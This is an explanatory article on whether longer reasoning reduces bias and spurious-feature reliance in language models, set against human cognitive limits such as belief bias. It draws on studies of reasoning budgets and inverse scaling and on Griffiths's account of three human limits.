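Raising the ceiling on reasoning tokens was a poor way to make the models reason more. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens with ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 regardless of the ceiling, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest ceiling in 79% of its answers. Kraishan therefore compared the bias scores with the number of tokens the models actually used.

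Using more tokens did not reliably reduce the bias in any model, and the reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly. Models were pulled toward the irrelevant number, as people are, but on four of the other five biases all seven models tended to shift in the opposite direction from people. Asking a model to restate every number in the question before answering reduced the irrelevant number's pull on all five descriptions used to test this, but with so few descriptions the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

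These results come from one researcher, who tested five descriptions per bias over a narrow range of reasoning lengths, so the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit of longer reasoning. The biases also differ from the shortcuts in image networks. A person who follows an irrelevant number may be saving effort, but nobody knows why a language model does it. The models' shifts in the opposite direction might have occurred because the models had seen many descriptions of these famous biases.

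Longer reasoning can make a model rely on a spurious feature. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor (correlation 0.73). Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well, and its predictions got worse. Giving the model examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

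The effect varied between models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with longer reasoning, while Qwen3-32B got better and several others showed no clear trend. All of these models are at least a year old. Still, the correction by examples shows that the model already had enough computation to use the right feature but lacked evidence about which feature was right.

In a simpler task from the same experiments, models had to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, after reading irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned for longer. Other trivial questions were worded to resemble famous paradoxes. One mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Some models recognised the paradox and tried to solve it instead.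 OpenAI's o3 did better when extra irrelevant statements made the paradox harder to recognise, so its shortcut was to rely on the familiar wording.

Part of this evidence comes from asking each question five times and comparing the shorter answers with the longer ones. In this comparison, confusion may be causing longer answers, rather than length causing confusion. The experiments that set the reasoning budget avoid this problem, and they also produced declines, although less consistently.

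*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared how many tokens two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote on six kinds of reasoning problem with how long people took to solve them. The models wrote more tokens on the kinds of problem that took people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89. Within each kind, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. Changing the models' effort setting from low to high barely changed the token counts or the correlations. Hu and Wang infer that training determines how much a model writes for each problem, and that the setting only limits the maximum.

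People took longer over sums that require carrying a digit when the sums were written in numerals, but not reliably when they were written in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. But the correlation across kinds of problem rests on only six data points. Other researchers have objected that models write at length even about 2 + 2, and that the same problems can be hard for two systems that solve them differently. Gema and colleagues also found that irrelevant statements made models write more, although the question was no harder.

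In these experiments, extra computation helps models on puzzles that take many steps, though it does not reliably make them ignore a plausible but irrelevant feature. For people, more time reduced belief bias. The findings are not strictly comparable, because the researchers who varied the models' reasoning did not use the syllogisms that Evans and Curtis-Holmes gave to people.

### Three human limits

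People have a limited lifetime in which to learn, a single brain with a fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths argues that much of what we regard as typically human intelligence is an adaptation to these limits, so a machine without them need not share it.

Because life is short, a person gets little data and needs strong assumptions about what is worth learning. Exploring is also most useful early in life, when there is time left to use what one finds. The experiments with new categories are consistent with this. Children learned a shape category from one named pair of objects, and adults kept relying on shape after another feature had become more reliable. But a preference for shape can also develop without a shortage of data. Lu and colleagues' network acquired one from 1.5 million labelled pictures because the early pictures were of poor quality.

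Limited computation should lead people to break problems into parts. Griffiths contrasts this with Go programs, whose moves can puzzle experts because they serve no recognisable intermediate goal and only improve the chance of winning many moves later. The best evidence for this part of the account comes from the syllogism experiments, where people with less time or memory relied more on belief, and the mazes, where planners kept in mind only the obstacles they needed. It is harder to explain on this account why language models show belief bias, since they face neither a deadline nor a memory load in the human sense, unless they learned the bias from human text.

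People cannot copy the contents of each other's brains, so they need language and teaching, whereas anyone can copy a network's parameters exactly. None of the experiments deliberately varied this limit on people. In the closest one, Malhotra and colleagues told participants which feature to use, but participants still did not learn to use the colour of a single bar, so finding the feature was not the only difficulty.

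Griffiths also predicts that machines should become more like people when they face the same limits, as would a space probe that has to decide quickly with little power and a slow connection to Earth. Binz and Endres's penalized networks support this on a small scale. But Griffiths's account does not predict which features a person will find easy to compute. That has to come from measurements like those in the table, which labels a quantity "measured" if researchers recorded or counted it and "inferred" if they deduced it from behaviour or from how the system works.

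| Cost | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a feature | Measured: people learned the colour of a whole object within 100 trials, but not the colour of one bar in 500. Inferred: whether memory or past experience caused the difference. | Measured: the number of examples that small networks need for the colour or the shape of digits. Inferred: the same cost for features in ordinary photographs. |
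| Extracting it for an answer | Measured: with ten seconds per syllogism, people follow logic less and belief more. Inferred: that checking the premises is what takes the time. | Measured: an ordinary image network does the same arithmetic for any feature, while language models write more tokens on harder problems. |
| Remembering it | Measured: remembering dots lowers accuracy when belief and logic conflict. Inferred: how many bar colours people can track, and the price of 1 point per obstacle in the mazes. | Measured: a network of a given size stores the same number of parameters whichever rule it learns. Inferred: that people resemble networks that pay for complexity. |
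| Making an error | Measured: a 50-pence reward did not significantly improve choices in the card task. Inferred: the price of serious errors, such as failing to recognise a tiger. | Measured: the training loss, which gives no reason to abandon a shortcut that fits every label. Inferred: the harm to users when the shortcut later fails. |
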